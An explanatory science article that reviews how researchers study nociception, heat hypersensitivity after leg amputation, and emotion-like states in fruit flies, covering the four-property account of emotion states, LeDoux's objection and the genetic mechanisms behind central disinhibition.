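# Lasting pain sensitivity and emotion-like states in fruit flies

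## Nociception, pain, emotion states and feelings

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is about three millimetres long, and biologists have bred it in laboratories for more than a century, mostly to study genes. Neuroscientists now also use it to study conditions that are unpleasant in people, such as chronic pain and fear. This work has led some of them to wonder what an insect can feel.

A week after losing a leg, fruit flies try to escape from a surface heated to 38°C, which intact flies mostly tolerate. Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* that this hypersensitivity lasts for more than three weeks. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, Gibson and colleagues (2015) passed a dark paddle several times over an enclosure where flies were feeding.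 The flies left the food and did not return immediately when the paddle stopped. The more times it had passed, the longer they took to return.

In both animals, a change in the nervous system appears to have outlasted the event that caused it. A person with a similar change would probably call it soreness or fear. A fly cannot describe its state, and the change might come with an unpleasant experience or with no experience at all. Ordinary words like "pain" and "fear" make the problem harder because each covers several things that usually occur together in people but can occur separately.

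### Nociception and pain

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging or nearly damaging stimuli, whether or not the animal feels anything. Such stimuli are called noxious, and the sensory neurons that respond to them are called nociceptors. The standard vocabulary comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), a professional body of pain researchers and clinicians, whose *Pain Terms* (2011) notes that nociception does not necessarily imply a sensation of pain. For example, *The Consciousness of Pain* reports that researchers have detected nociceptive signals in patients under general anaesthesia, who feel nothing. A milder example is that healthy people shift their posture throughout the day to protect themselves from injury without noticing why.

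The current IASP definition, explained in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020), describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. Pain usually comes with an injury, such as a burnt finger, but it can also occur where there is no tissue left to damage, as in phantom limb pain, which people feel in an arm or leg they no longer have.

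In notes to the definition, Raja and colleagues make two points that matter for flies. Activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, and an inability to communicate does not rule it out, in humans or other animals. The older definition, from 1979, included experiences "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require speech. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues told the task force revising the definition that this wording confused what pain is with how an observer can detect it. The new definition covers only what pain is. A fly in pain would be having a certain kind of unpleasant experience, but the definition includes no test for that.

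### Sensitization, allodynia and hyperalgesia

Sensitization is an increased response to a stimulus after injury or repeated stimulation. For a few days after a sunburn, for example, a warm shower or a shirt collar hurts. The change can occur in the skin's nociceptors, the central nervous system, or both.

Clinicians distinguish two forms of heightened pain sensitivity. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, illustrates them with a cotton swab. A patient who feels pain when a doctor brushes the swab lightly over the skin may have allodynia, which is pain from a stimulus that normally causes none. Pressing hard normally causes some pain, but a patient who feels far too much of it has hyperalgesia. The same injury can produce both.

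The clinical definitions of allodynia and hyperalgesia contain the word "pain", so applying them literally to a fly would assume that it can feel pain. Insect research therefore needs behavioural definitions. A fly shows allodynia if it tries to escape from a normally harmless stimulus, and hyperalgesia if it responds more strongly than usual to a noxious one. The IASP reserves the term "sensitization" for cases where the input and output of the neurons are both known, but *Descending control of nociception in insects?* applies it to any insect whose protective behaviour grows stronger or starts at a lower threshold.

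Not every author keeps to this distinction between nociception and pain. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, a 2026 study that also removes a leg from flies, infers that healthy flies perceive a 42°C surface as painful because they jump on it. The jumping is good evidence of nociception, but calling the temperature painful does not settle whether the jumping is also evidence of pain. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) are more careful in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, where they treat allodynia and hyperalgesia as ways to study chronic pain-like states without proving pain.

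### Three things that "emotion" can mean

The vocabulary of emotion has a similar problem, because English uses "fear" for a behaviour such as running away, a brain state and a feeling. *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, Caltech's account of the shadow experiment, uses the example of a gunshot. Someone who hears one may duck or run. For some minutes afterwards, the person is also likely to startle at a car backfiring and to forget about lunch. The simplest explanation is that the shot put the brain into a state that alters many responses at once. The person also feels afraid.

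In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (2014), the Caltech neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs define an emotion state as a state of the central nervous system that particular stimuli trigger and that causes changes in behaviour, the body and thinking in parallel. They reserve the word "emotion" for this state rather than for the feelings it also causes in humans. The definition leaves open whether it causes feelings in other animals. To recognise emotion states across species, they propose a set of general properties, chiefly persistence, scalability, valence and generalization, which they describe without reference to consciousness.

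This is a minority view in psychology. William James argued in 1884 that the order is the reverse, so that a person who meets a bear feels afraid because they run away. Most researchers on human emotion now treat all these elements as parts of the emotion. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (Paul, Sher and colleagues, 2020) lists five: feeling, cognition, readiness to act, outward expression and physiology. A fly that had everything except the feeling would therefore have an emotion state in Anderson and Adolphs's sense, but only four of the five components. Under either scheme, scientists can study the rest of an emotion without first deciding whether the animal feels it. Anderson and Adolphs compare this with vision research, in which scientists have learned a great deal about how animals see without explaining conscious visual experience.

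The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would reserve "emotion" and "fear" for conscious experience and speak of "survival circuits" in animals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the practical worry behind this. The circuits that make an animal freeze may differ from those that produce the experience of fear in humans, so a laboratory that calls the freezing circuits "fear circuits" may develop anxiety treatments that act on the wrong part of the brain. Critics reply that nobody requires proof of consciousness for other mental functions. Researchers say a monkey remembers a picture if it looks longer at a new one, without proof that it consciously recalls anything. Many researchers use "fear-like" or "anxiety-like" to show that they take no position on consciousness.

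LeDoux's worry about drug development is fair, but the argument over names doesn't settle anything about the fly. Two people can agree on every observation of the fly by the food patch, even if one says it has an emotion state and the other says it has an active survival circuit, and still not know whether it feels anything.

"Affect" needs a qualifier for the same reason. In human psychology it often refers to states that a person experiences as pleasant or unpleasant, while Paul and colleagues use it for any positive or negative state in an animal, conscious or not. Felt affect is narrower and means a pleasant or unpleasant conscious experience. The hurt of a burn and the dread after a gunshot are both felt affect, so the injured fly and the frightened-looking one both raise the question of whether flies have felt affect.

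### What researchers can measure in an animal that cannot report

Behaviour is easier to measure than a central state. A camera and tracking software can log how fast each fly walks, when it jumps and how long it stays away from food. Researchers usually begin by inferring a central state from behaviour that continues after the stimulus has ended. But the state consists of activity and chemistry in the nervous system, so they can also measure it with instruments. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons*, for instance, links the effect of threat on a fly's vision to rhythmic activity in one group of neurons.

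No instrument directly measures feelings. The best way to find out what healthy adult humans feel is still to ask them, although they may misremember, describe it badly or lie. Brain recordings do not avoid this problem, because scientists learned which brain activity goes with conscious experience largely by comparing it with what people reported. Flies cannot report what they feel, so there is nothing to compare their brain activity with. Paul and colleagues distinguish two problems. Nobody knows for sure which species are conscious, and there is no established method for finding out what conscious species feel.

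Even in people, behaviour is a weak substitute for a person's own report of their feelings. Some neurological disorders make patients laugh or cry without feeling happy or sad. William Gibson, first author of the shadow study, told Caltech that the work "cannot get at the question of whether or not flies have feelings".

Neither insects nor mice can report their emotions, so the evidence that they feel them is indirect and can make felt affect more or less probable without proving it. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, argue that the question is no harder for insects than for other non-human animals. This is true of the missing report but less clear overall, because a mouse brain shares far more of its structure with a human brain than an insect brain does. How much weight that similarity deserves depends on which theory of consciousness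 is true.

### Why the fruit fly

If experiments can't measure a feeling, they can at most identify the state behind the behaviour. Few animals are as convenient for studying that state as the fruit fly, which breeds quickly and costs little to keep. Biologists can also learn about other animals from its genes. They first described TRP channels in flies, and this family of proteins is now central to the study of pain in mammals.

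The fruit fly has a small nervous system, with about 140,000 neurons in the brain and about 20,000 in the ventral nerve cord, which serves the legs and wings and is comparable to a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and presents a wiring map, or connectome, of one female fly's brain and cord. Only about 1,800 neurons ascend from the cord to the brain and about 1,300 descend, so a researcher studying how damage to a leg could affect the brain has a fairly short list of cells to examine.

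A map of a male fly followed the same year. It contains 166,700 neurons, while the first connectome of any animal, a worm's, covered 302. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* sorts the male fly's neurons into 11,710 types that researchers can identify from one animal to the next, so they can study the same type in hundreds of flies. The female map is still partly unfinished, with identified cells on both sides of only 18% of its synapses (the junctions between neurons). Even a finished map shows only which neurons connect, and a state that lasts for minutes or weeks may depend on slow chemical changes that don't alter the wiring.

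Researchers find out what a neuron does by interfering with it, usually with a two-part genetic system. Gal4 is a yeast protein that switches on any gene placed next to a short stretch of DNA called UAS. One stock of flies, called a Gal4 driver, makes the protein in a chosen type of cell. Another stock carries UAS in front of the gene the researcher wants to switch on. The offspring of the two stocks switch on that gene in the chosen cells, and only there if the driver makes Gal4 in no other cells.

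The added gene determines what happens to the cells:

- A gene for tetanus toxin silences neurons by blocking the release of their chemical signals.
- RNA interference makes the cell destroy the messages from one of its own genes. The neuron keeps working but has much less of one protein, such as a receptor.
- A channel that opens in warmth or under light makes the neurons fire when the experimenter warms the flies or turns on a lamp. Light can also switch neurons off, with a different protein.

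Warmth is an awkward trigger in a study of heat sensitivity because the flies' heat sensors also respond to it.

With these tools, a researcher can silence a neuron to test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, or activate it when nothing else would cause the behaviour to test whether it is sufficient. In *Serotonin distinctly controls behavioral states in restrained and freely moving Drosophila*, switching on a broad set of neurons that use the chemical serotonin made restrained flies keep still more, and switching the neurons off made them struggle more. Activity in these neurons is therefore sufficient to increase stillness, and some of that activity is necessary for restrained flies to keep still as much as they usually do.

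Anderson and Adolphs see the main advantage of an animal like the fly as the ability to switch neurons on and off to test whether an emotion state causes behaviour or behaviour causes the state. Psychologists who only observe emotions have argued over this question since William James. The method does not work for feelings, because nobody has a way to detect one appearing or disappearing in a fly.

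Showing that neurons are necessary for a behavior also does not show that they affect sensitivity. A fly needs its leg motor neurons to jump away from heat, so silencing them would abolish the jump but leave the fly's sensitivity unchanged. When silencing neurons stops flies from jumping, researchers therefore have to check that the flies can still move normally, as Khuong and colleagues did when they silenced sensory neurons in injured flies.

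## The four-property account of emotion states

Charles Darwin wrote in 1872 that even insects express anger, terror, jealousy and love through the sounds they make by rubbing parts of their bodies together. He gave no rule for recognising an emotion in an insect beyond his own intuition. With mammals, scientists can look for similarities to people. For example, frightened rats need the amygdala to freeze, and this brain structure is also important for fear in humans. Flies have no amygdala, so Anderson and Adolphs looked for general properties that emotions share, whether the emotion is fear or joy and whether the animal is a person or a worm. They call these properties emotion primitives. They think researchers should ask whether a fly has any central state with these properties, rather than whether it has fear.

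### Emotion as a cause of behaviour

In this account, an emotion state causes its effects in parallel. When a person meets a bear, the heart speeds up, stress hormones rise, attention changes, and the person runs and feels afraid. The same state causes both the running and the feeling, rather than one causing the other. The effects can also alter the state, for example when the brain detects the pounding heart.

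For James, by contrast, the fear is the person's awareness of the running and the pounding heart. Appraisal theories, which are common in the psychology of human emotion, describe an emotion as a continuing evaluation of a situation, during which body, behaviour and feelings change together. Anderson and Adolphs agree that these changes are coordinated, but they count the racing heart and the running as effects of the emotion, while appraisal theorists count them as parts of it.

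Researchers can test whether something is part of an emotion state or an effect of it by intervening. Adolphs (2026) gives two human examples in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*. People can be afraid in a dream, so the retina is not part of the fear. A completely paralysed person can also be afraid, so the neurons that drive the muscles are not part of it either.

Anderson and Adolphs borrow a test for central states in flies from research on the body clock. Flies have daily rhythms in behaviour, physiology and metabolism. When geneticists altered a component of the central clock, all the rhythms changed together, but when they altered the machinery of a single rhythm, only that one changed. If a central state of threat works the same way, manipulating the neurons that hold it should change fleeing, feeding and everything else it controls in a coordinated way. If researchers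 can only alter these behaviours one at a time, there is little reason to think a central state controls them.

This test requires some idea of which neurons to manipulate. The four properties are useful earlier, for identifying behaviours that a central state might be causing.

### Scalability

A state is scalable if it can be weaker or stronger and its effects vary with its intensity. People can be annoyed, angry or furious. Darwin described how a startled horse may do anything from glancing at an unexpected object to leaping violently aside. Sometimes the behaviour also changes in kind as the state intensifies. An animal that notices a distant predator may freeze, which makes it harder to spot, and then run when the predator gets close. Anderson and Adolphs found few switches of this sort in flies, although fighting flies do have milder and fiercer forms of attack. The shadow experiment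 provides a simpler example in flies, which stayed away from food for longer when there were more shadows.

A scalable response varies in strength, unlike behaviour that either happens or does not. In crayfish and squid, for example, a very small number of cells called command neurons set off a complete escape movement when they fire. Adolphs describes such circuits as generally binary. Researchers can test for scalability by presenting threats of different strengths and measuring the response to each. If the response is always the same size, it is not scalable.

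The measurements have to come from individual flies. If every fly either jumped or stayed put, and a stronger threat made more of them jump, the group average would rise smoothly even though no single fly had a graded response.

Even clear evidence that a response scales with the stimulus rules out only some reflexes, because other reflexes scale too. The pupil of the eye, for example, narrows more in bright light than in dim light, so Adolphs's claim that reflexes are all-or-none is too broad.

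### Valence

Valence is whether a state is positive or negative, which animals show by approaching or avoiding something. Anderson and Adolphs connect it with Darwin's principle of antithesis, the idea that opposite emotions produce opposite movements, as when the mouth turns up in happiness and down in sadness. They suggest the position of a male's wings as a possible example in flies. He holds one wing out sideways and vibrates it to sing to a female, but raises both wings to threaten a rival.

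This example is weak because opposite postures do not show that courtship is positive for the fly and fighting negative. In a human case that Anderson and Adolphs themselves mention, fear widens the eyes and nostrils and disgust narrows them, yet both emotions are unpleasant.

Learning provides a better test. In an experiment that they cite, Ulrike Heberlein and colleagues exposed male flies to an odour during mating, and the males later preferred a place that smelled of it. If they had ignored or avoided the odour, that would have been evidence against the idea that mating puts a male into a positive state.

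Valence is the least useful of the four properties for telling an emotion state from a reflex. Pulling a hand off a hot pan is also avoidance, and Adolphs now regards valence as a feature that emotions inherited from reflexes. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a different objection in *On the Nature of Fear*, a 2019 debate between six researchers in Scientific American. She argues that valence and arousal summarise the condition of the body and may be present in every waking moment, so although they can be intense during an emotion, finding them does not show that one is occurring.

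### Persistence

A persistent state outlasts the stimulus that caused it. After a threat, a person's heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes. Flies that receive repeated puffs of air walk around more and keep doing so after the puffs stop. Dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to influence one another, controls how long this extra walking lasts.

A simple reflex should end when its stimulus ends, so researchers can test for persistence by removing the stimulus and continuing to measure the flies' behavior. Flies that return to normal at once have no persistent state. If the response continues, the researcher still has to find out what sustains it. Sunburnt skin stays sensitive for days partly because its nociceptors have changed, which requires no lasting state in the brain. A smell that lingers in the apparatus could also keep flies moving after its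 supply is turned off.

Adolphs describes two ways a nervous system could sustain a state. Neurons connected in loops can keep exciting one another after the original input has gone. Neurons can also release slow-acting chemicals, especially small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, whose effects last much longer than an ordinary signal between two cells.

### Generalization

Generalization means that a state caused in one situation changes behaviour in another. Someone who narrowly avoids a car crash on the way to work may snap at a colleague an hour later. In 2014, Anderson and Adolphs suggested looking for this in insects that react to a shadow. The reaction may be just a reflex if the shadow only triggers an immediate escape, but an internal state is more likely if it also changes how the insect later responds to something unrelated. Gibson and colleagues published a version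 of this test the following year, in which flies abandoned their food.

Restlessness can look like generalization, because a fly that walks faster for any reason will probably spend less time on a patch of food. The evidence for generalization is therefore stronger if the fly makes a different choice than if it only moves at a different speed.

Anderson and Adolphs add two related features. Many stimuli can lead to the same state, which they call fan-in, and the state can have many effects, which they call fan-out. A bear, a gun or the thought of either can frighten a person, who may then hide, run or fight back. The knee-jerk reflex, by contrast, has one cause, a tap below the kneecap, and one effect, a kick.

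Darwin's example of fan-in was an adult cat kneading a blanket. Kittens knead their mother to make her milk flow. He thought that the soft blanket evoked the same pleasant state as nursing, and that this state produced the same movement.

Learning can add new causes of an emotion state. A mouse that repeatedly hears a tone just before an electric shock learns to respond to the tone alone. It may jump at the shock but freeze at the tone. This suggests that the tone evokes a state that can produce more than one response, rather than simply becoming a new trigger for jumping.

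Some elaborate behaviour lacks these features. Zebrafish larvae hunt single-celled animals with coordinated, persistent movements. But Adolphs does not count this as an emotion, because particular kinds of visual motion trigger the hunt and the route from visual input to the swimming muscles is short.

### Why four properties may not be four findings

Tests for the four properties may not provide four separate pieces of evidence. Anderson and Adolphs point out that persistence could be a natural result of the mechanism behind scalability. To respond more strongly to repeated threats, a nervous system has to add them up, and a circuit that adds up inputs usually has to store the total, which can remain after the inputs have stopped.

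A quantity that builds up with each threat and then decays, which engineers call a leaky integrator, could make a fly's agitation persist and also last longer after more threats. Suppose each threat adds one unit to such a quantity in the fly's brain, the quantity halves every ten seconds, and the fly is agitated while the quantity exceeds one unit. If the threats arrive almost together, the agitation lasts about ten seconds after two threats, twenty after four and thirty after eight. In general, it lasts for *h* × log₂(*x*/*θ*), where *x* is the total, *h* is the half-life and *θ* is the threshold.

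Recordings from mice suggest that brains can combine the two properties in this way. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) reports that, in mating female mice, neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, show a pattern of activity called a line attractor. The activity of the group of neurons can settle at many points along a line, and it tends to stay near the point it has reached until new input moves it. The activity climbed along the line during copulation and held its position through the pauses. The position therefore represents the strength of the state, and the tendency to stay there makes the state persist. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd, Nair and colleagues reported causal evidence for such a mechanism in male mice.

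Generalization is not fully independent of persistence either, because a state that persists is still present when the animal starts another behaviour and can affect that too. A single stored quantity could therefore pass all four tests if it made a fly avoid things and influenced more than one behaviour.

Anderson and Adolphs allow that evolution may have assembled emotions from separate mechanisms, some of which also have other functions. A fly might then pass each test for a different reason, with no single state behind the results. Counting properties cannot distinguish a single state from separate mechanisms, but the body-clock test can, because it shows whether one manipulation changes several behaviours together.

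### Hunger and sleepiness

Hunger fits the four properties well. It grows with time since the last meal and persists until the animal eats. People usually find it unpleasant, and animals work to end it. It also changes how animals respond to the world. In hungry flies, certain neurons become more active and release dopamine onto the endings of the cells that taste sugar, so those cells respond more strongly to the same amount of sugar. Anderson and Adolphs use this as an example, and note that some researchers call hunger a "homeostatic emotion", one that helps keep the body in balance.

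Sleepiness fits the four properties nearly as well. It builds up with time awake, lasts until the animal sleeps and affects almost everything the animal does. Its valence is less clear, since drowsiness can be pleasant in bed but unpleasant while driving.

Most people would not call either of these an emotion, and Adolphs now excludes hunger and thirst because, unlike fear of a predator, they are not about a stimulus in the environment. He excludes moods because they are not brief, and pain because it concerns the body and is not differentiated enough. These distinctions are sensible, but they do not come from the four properties. An experiment that finds scalability, valence, persistence and generalization shows that an internal state is redirecting behaviour. A researcher also has to consider what caused the state before calling it fear-like.

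Because Adolphs's current usage excludes pain, heat hypersensitivity in flies that have lost a leg would not be an emotion even if it had all four properties. That doesn't settle whether it hurts, because a state can fall outside this definition and still be felt. Hunger and pain are among the most insistent feelings people have.

### LeDoux's objection to the word

In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), Joseph LeDoux also groups hunger and fear-like behaviour together, under the term "survival circuits". These include circuits for defence, energy supply, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. An active circuit prioritises some responses and suppresses others, arouses the brain and body, directs attention and promotes learning. LeDoux calls the combined result a "global organismic state" and thinks invertebrates may have such states too. His idea is very similar to Anderson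 and Adolphs's central state.

LeDoux rejects the word "emotion" for this state. In his view, a feeling of fear arises when a person's conscious, cognitive systems detect the state, interpret it and label it. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he argues that humans inherited a defensive circuit from their ancestors, while fear itself is a product of cognitive circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

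Part of LeDoux's evidence comes from people. Threatening images shown too briefly to notice can activate the amygdala and cause bodily reactions in people who say they feel no fear. LeDoux argues that if the circuit can work without the feeling in humans, it is misleading to call it a fear circuit in any animal. In an essay in Nautilus, he writes that it makes no sense to use "emotion" for these behaviours in any organism, including humans.

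Anderson and Adolphs replied in a 2018 essay for the Simons Foundation that neuroscientists already use "vision" and "memory" without implying conscious experience and can do the same with "emotion". In Scientific American, Adolphs added that people recognise fear in themselves by feeling it, in others by what they say or do, and in animals by behaviour alone. He argued that we have the same type of evidence about other people and animals, so the word should mean the same thing for both.

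The results with unnoticed images are consistent with both positions. LeDoux takes them to show that the circuit does not produce fear, while Anderson and Adolphs could call the result a fear state without a feeling. *Animal emotion* (2018) describes definitions like theirs as prescriptive, because they set the meaning of "emotion" for research on animals. Researchers who use different prescriptive definitions can reach different conclusions about which species have emotions. They therefore have good reason to state their definition, but the possibility of different conclusions does not make Anderson and Adolphs's definition wrong.

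LeDoux and Adolphs also differ in a way that better vocabulary would not resolve. LeDoux thinks that a survival state becomes a feeling only if further cognitive machinery represents it. Adolphs takes no position on how the state and the feeling are related. If LeDoux is right, a fly without that machinery could have a complete survival state and feel nothing.

### The account in 2026

Researchers still use the framework. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* (2026) applies it to flies exploring an open arena. But the list of properties has grown, and Adolphs calls the current version provisional. One addition is priority over behaviour, meaning that an emotion can interrupt whatever the animal is doing. Reflexes already have both priority and valence. In Adolphs's view, generalization and scalability begin to distinguish emotions from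 reflexes.

*Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) lists seven properties, adding coordination of the whole body, automaticity and social communication to the original four. It warns that defensive behaviour alone is not evidence of an emotional state. Adding automaticity does not help to separate emotions from reflexes, since reflexes are automatic too. Requiring social communication could exclude real emotions, because a person can be terrified with nobody there to see it.

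Adolphs also describes cases between reflexes and true emotions, such as the courtship displays of birds. These displays have priority, valence and persistence, and they involve complicated sequences of movements. But they tend to be all-or-none, and only specific stimuli trigger them. He expects biologists to find many such cases, and thinks the line between reflexes and true emotions may turn out to be largely a convention.

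In their 2018 essay, Adolphs and Anderson wrote that the fly's response to an overhead shadow justified the label "emotion primitive". In his 2026 review, Adolphs writes that the rather stereotyped behaviour of insects does not yet show the full flexibility of mammalian emotions, because some of the features are missing. He sees this behaviour as evidence of the simpler building blocks from which emotions probably evolved, but calls even that conclusion speculative until scientists have compared many more species.

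## Heat hypersensitivity after the loss of a leg

Fly larvae become more sensitive to heat after an ultraviolet burn, but the effect fades within about a day, and the larvae turn into pupae soon afterwards. To study anything comparable to chronic pain, Khuong and colleagues needed an injury that adult flies would survive for weeks, so they cut off a leg.

### Jumping on a hot plate

The researchers removed the right middle leg from week-old flies by cutting through the femur, one of the leg's long upper segments, with fine scissors. Between one and 21 days later, they put the flies, ten at a time, into a clear plastic chamber on an electrically heated surface. The chamber was 5.5 centimetres across and only 3 millimetres high, so the flies could jump but not escape. The researchers held the surface at 25°C, 30°C, 35°C and 38°C for two minutes each, then at 42°C for one minute. They filmed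 the flies from above and counted the jumps without knowing which flies had lost a leg. They tested nine groups, or ninety flies, in each condition.

Intact flies rarely jumped at 38°C or below. At 42°C, which can kill a fly within minutes, each fly jumped about three times a minute. This response depended on *TrpA1* and *painless*, two genes that nociceptors need to detect heat.

For the first two days after the amputation, injured flies behaved like intact ones. By day 5 they jumped more than intact flies at 38°C. The difference peaked by day 7 and was still present on day 21. At 42°C, injured flies jumped no more than intact flies, so in behavioural terms they had allodynia but not hyperalgesia. They walked at the same speed as intact flies, so the extra jumping was not just a result of being more active.

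The absence of hyperalgesia is less certain than the allodynia. The flies reached 42°C right after two minutes at 38°C. The injured flies had already been jumping at 38°C, so tiredness could have hidden a stronger response at 42°C. Both groups may also have been jumping about as often as a fly can at 42°C.

### How the injury removes inhibition

The delay of several days suggests that a slow change caused the hypersensitivity, rather than the cut itself. Khuong and colleagues first examined the stump and found that its remaining nociceptors degenerated over the same seven days. When they stimulated the stump electrically, the flies' escape muscles did not respond. Oversensitive nerve endings in the stump therefore could not explain the jumping.

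Some neurons in the ventral nerve cord release GABA, a chemical that makes other neurons less active. By day 7, GABA staining had fallen by about 40% on both sides of the part of the cord that serves the middle legs. It fell less in the parts serving the front and hind legs, and did not fall in the brain. A separate count of the nuclei of GABA neurons also fell by about 40%, and more of the remaining cells contained active caspase, an enzyme that dismantles a cell from within. Together, these results indicate that the neurons had died, rather than only containing less GABA.

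GABA neurons do not extend into the leg, so the scissors could not have killed them directly. Khuong and colleagues propose this sequence:

1. The damaged nociceptors release acetylcholine, the chemical they use to excite other neurons.
2. The acetylcholine overexcites GABA neurons in the cord through a receptor that contains a protein called nAChRα1.
3. The GABA neurons start to make Twist, a protein that controls other genes and is best known for its role in embryos.
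4. Twist leads to the activation of caspase, and the GABA neurons die.
5. Signals from the remaining nociceptors now meet less inhibition, so a 38°C surface can trigger an escape.

The result is central disinhibition, a loss of the signals that normally hold back responses in the central nervous system. Pain researchers already suspected that it contributes to neuropathic pain in mammals. Rodents can lose GABA signalling in the spinal cord after a nerve injury. Transplanting GABA neurons into the spinal cord can reverse allodynia in mice.

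Khuong and colleagues found Twist by searching the whole fly genome for genes whose suppression protected flies from nicotine. They used nicotine because it acts on acetylcholine receptors and can kill neurons by overexciting them. They found hundreds of such genes and tested the strongest candidates in injured flies. They then tested the proposed sequence of events by interfering with it at different points.

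| Change to the flies | GABA neurons after injury | Jumping at 38°C after injury |
|---|---|---|
| Tetanus toxin in nociceptors | No loss | No increase |
| Less nAChRα1 in GABA neurons | No loss | No increase |
| Less Twist in GABA neurons | No loss | No increase |
| A caspase inhibitor in GABA neurons | No loss | No increase |

Suppressing nAChRα1 also stopped Twist from rising, and suppressing Twist stopped caspase from becoming active, so nAChRα1 acts before Twist, and Twist before caspase. The surge of acetylcholine is inferred from these results and from the finding that nociceptors need acetylcholine, but not glutamate, another common transmitter, to make flies respond to heat. How Twist activates caspase is still unknown.

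The tetanus toxin result alone is little help in explaining the jumping, because flies whose nociceptors are silent do not jump from heat at any temperature. It does show that the GABA neurons survive if the nociceptors cannot signal to them. The caspase inhibitor gives the best evidence that cell death causes the allodynia, because it acted in the GABA neurons without affecting the heat sensors, and the injured flies did not become hypersensitive.

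To test whether losing GABA inhibition is sufficient for allodynia, Khuong and colleagues reduced either of two GABA receptors in the nociceptors of intact flies. These flies jumped at 38°C, which shows that weaker inhibition of nociceptors is enough to cause allodynia. The researchers conclude that the loss of central GABA inhibition is both necessary and sufficient. This goes slightly beyond the experiment, which made nociceptors less responsive to GABA but did not kill 40% of the GABA neurons in an intact fly.

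### The opposite leg and the head

An injury on the right that kills neurons on both sides of the cord should also affect the left leg. Khuong and colleagues applied brief electrical pulses to the left middle leg and recorded from a flight muscle at the end of the escape circuit. Seven days after the amputation, the muscle was more likely to respond than in intact flies, and its response started 0.2 milliseconds sooner and lasted 0.2 milliseconds longer. These timing differences are far too small to affect how a fly reacts to a hot plate, but they show that the circuit had changed on the uninjured side. Blocking cell death in the GABA neurons prevented both changes in timing.

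The researchers assume that acetylcholine from the damaged leg killed the GABA neurons on both sides. Alternatively, they suggest that a fly with five legs may use the opposite leg more, and that the extra activity from that leg could overexcite the GABA neurons.

Khuong and colleagues' experiments do not decide between the two explanations. They call the effect a genuine neuropathic response because silencing the injured sensory neurons prevents the loss of GABA. But the genetic driver they used silences nociceptors throughout the body, including those in the left leg, so the result would be the same if that leg's extra work caused the effect. Silencing the nociceptors of one leg at a time would distinguish the two explanations. If the left leg's extra work is responsible, the amputation still causes the flies' hypersensitivity, but nerve damage is not the direct cause.

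The team also removed the heads of some flies and stimulated a leg. The escape muscle no longer responded, although part of the escape circuit can still work without the brain. Khuong and colleagues conclude that escape from a stimulus to the leg requires "higher-order brain function" and is not a local reflex. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (Jones, Sustar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for nociceptors on the abdomen. Activating these cells with light made intact flies run and jump, while headless flies kicked and groomed the abdomen but never walked away.

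So the head is necessary, but the brain may not have to evaluate the stimulus. It may only relay the signal to neurons that run back down to the muscles, or provide steady input that keeps the nerve cord ready to act. The hypersensitivity also seems to originate in the cord, since the GABA neurons died there and not in the brain.

### A second laboratory

In July 2026, Mariya Prokhorenko and Jeremy Smyth of the Uniformed Services University in Maryland reported an independent repeat of the experiment in *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*. They anaesthetised all the flies with carbon dioxide and cut the right middle leg off some of them. The rest were sham controls, which went through everything except the injury. The researchers tested the same flies at 38°C one day before the injury and again one and seven days after it, and counted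 jumps without knowing which group each video showed.

The injured flies jumped no more than the sham controls on day 1 but significantly more on day 7, as in the original Sydney study. Males and females did not differ. Prokhorenko and Smyth also found fewer GABA neurons in the nerve cord after seven days. They did not test the flies after day 7, so the evidence that the hypersensitivity lasts for three weeks comes only from the Sydney study.

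Prokhorenko and Smyth were mainly interested in astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons and can influence their activity. Astrocytes use calcium as an internal signal. The researchers engineered them to make a green protein when their calcium rose and a red protein all the time, so the ratio of green to red showed how much calcium signalling had taken place over the previous 12 to 24 hours. The ratio stayed low for three days after the injury, rose sharply throughout the ventral nerve cord on day 4 and was almost back to normal on day 5. The rise came just before the flies in Sydney began to jump at 38°C. There is a similar delay in mice, whose cortical astrocytes have more calcium activity between three and six days after a nerve injury.

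Astrocytes store calcium in an internal compartment. When the store runs low, the protein Stim detects the drop and opens Orai channels in the cell's outer membrane, which let in more calcium. Prokhorenko and Smyth used RNA interference to reduce Stim or Orai in astrocytes only. Reducing either protein largely prevented the calcium rise on day 4, the loss of GABA neurons and the extra jumping on day 7. Intact flies with less Stim or Orai still jumped often at 42°C, so they could detect and escape heat.

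The researchers then gave intact flies a mutant Orai channel that is always open. Calcium constantly entered these flies' astrocytes, and they jumped at 38°C about as much as flies that had lost a leg a week earlier. Extra copies of the normal channel did not have this effect. The researchers did not count GABA neurons in this test, so it is unclear whether the open channel killed these neurons or made the flies hypersensitive in another way.

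The results for Orai are less clear than those for Stim. Reducing Orai in uninjured flies slightly increased their astrocyte calcium and their jumping at 38°C, and reduced their GABA. Prokhorenko and Smyth suggest that other calcium channels may compensate. The flies also had less Orai throughout development, which could have altered their astrocytes before any injury. The experiments also don't show whether astrocytes kill the GABA neurons directly or contribute to a longer chain of events.

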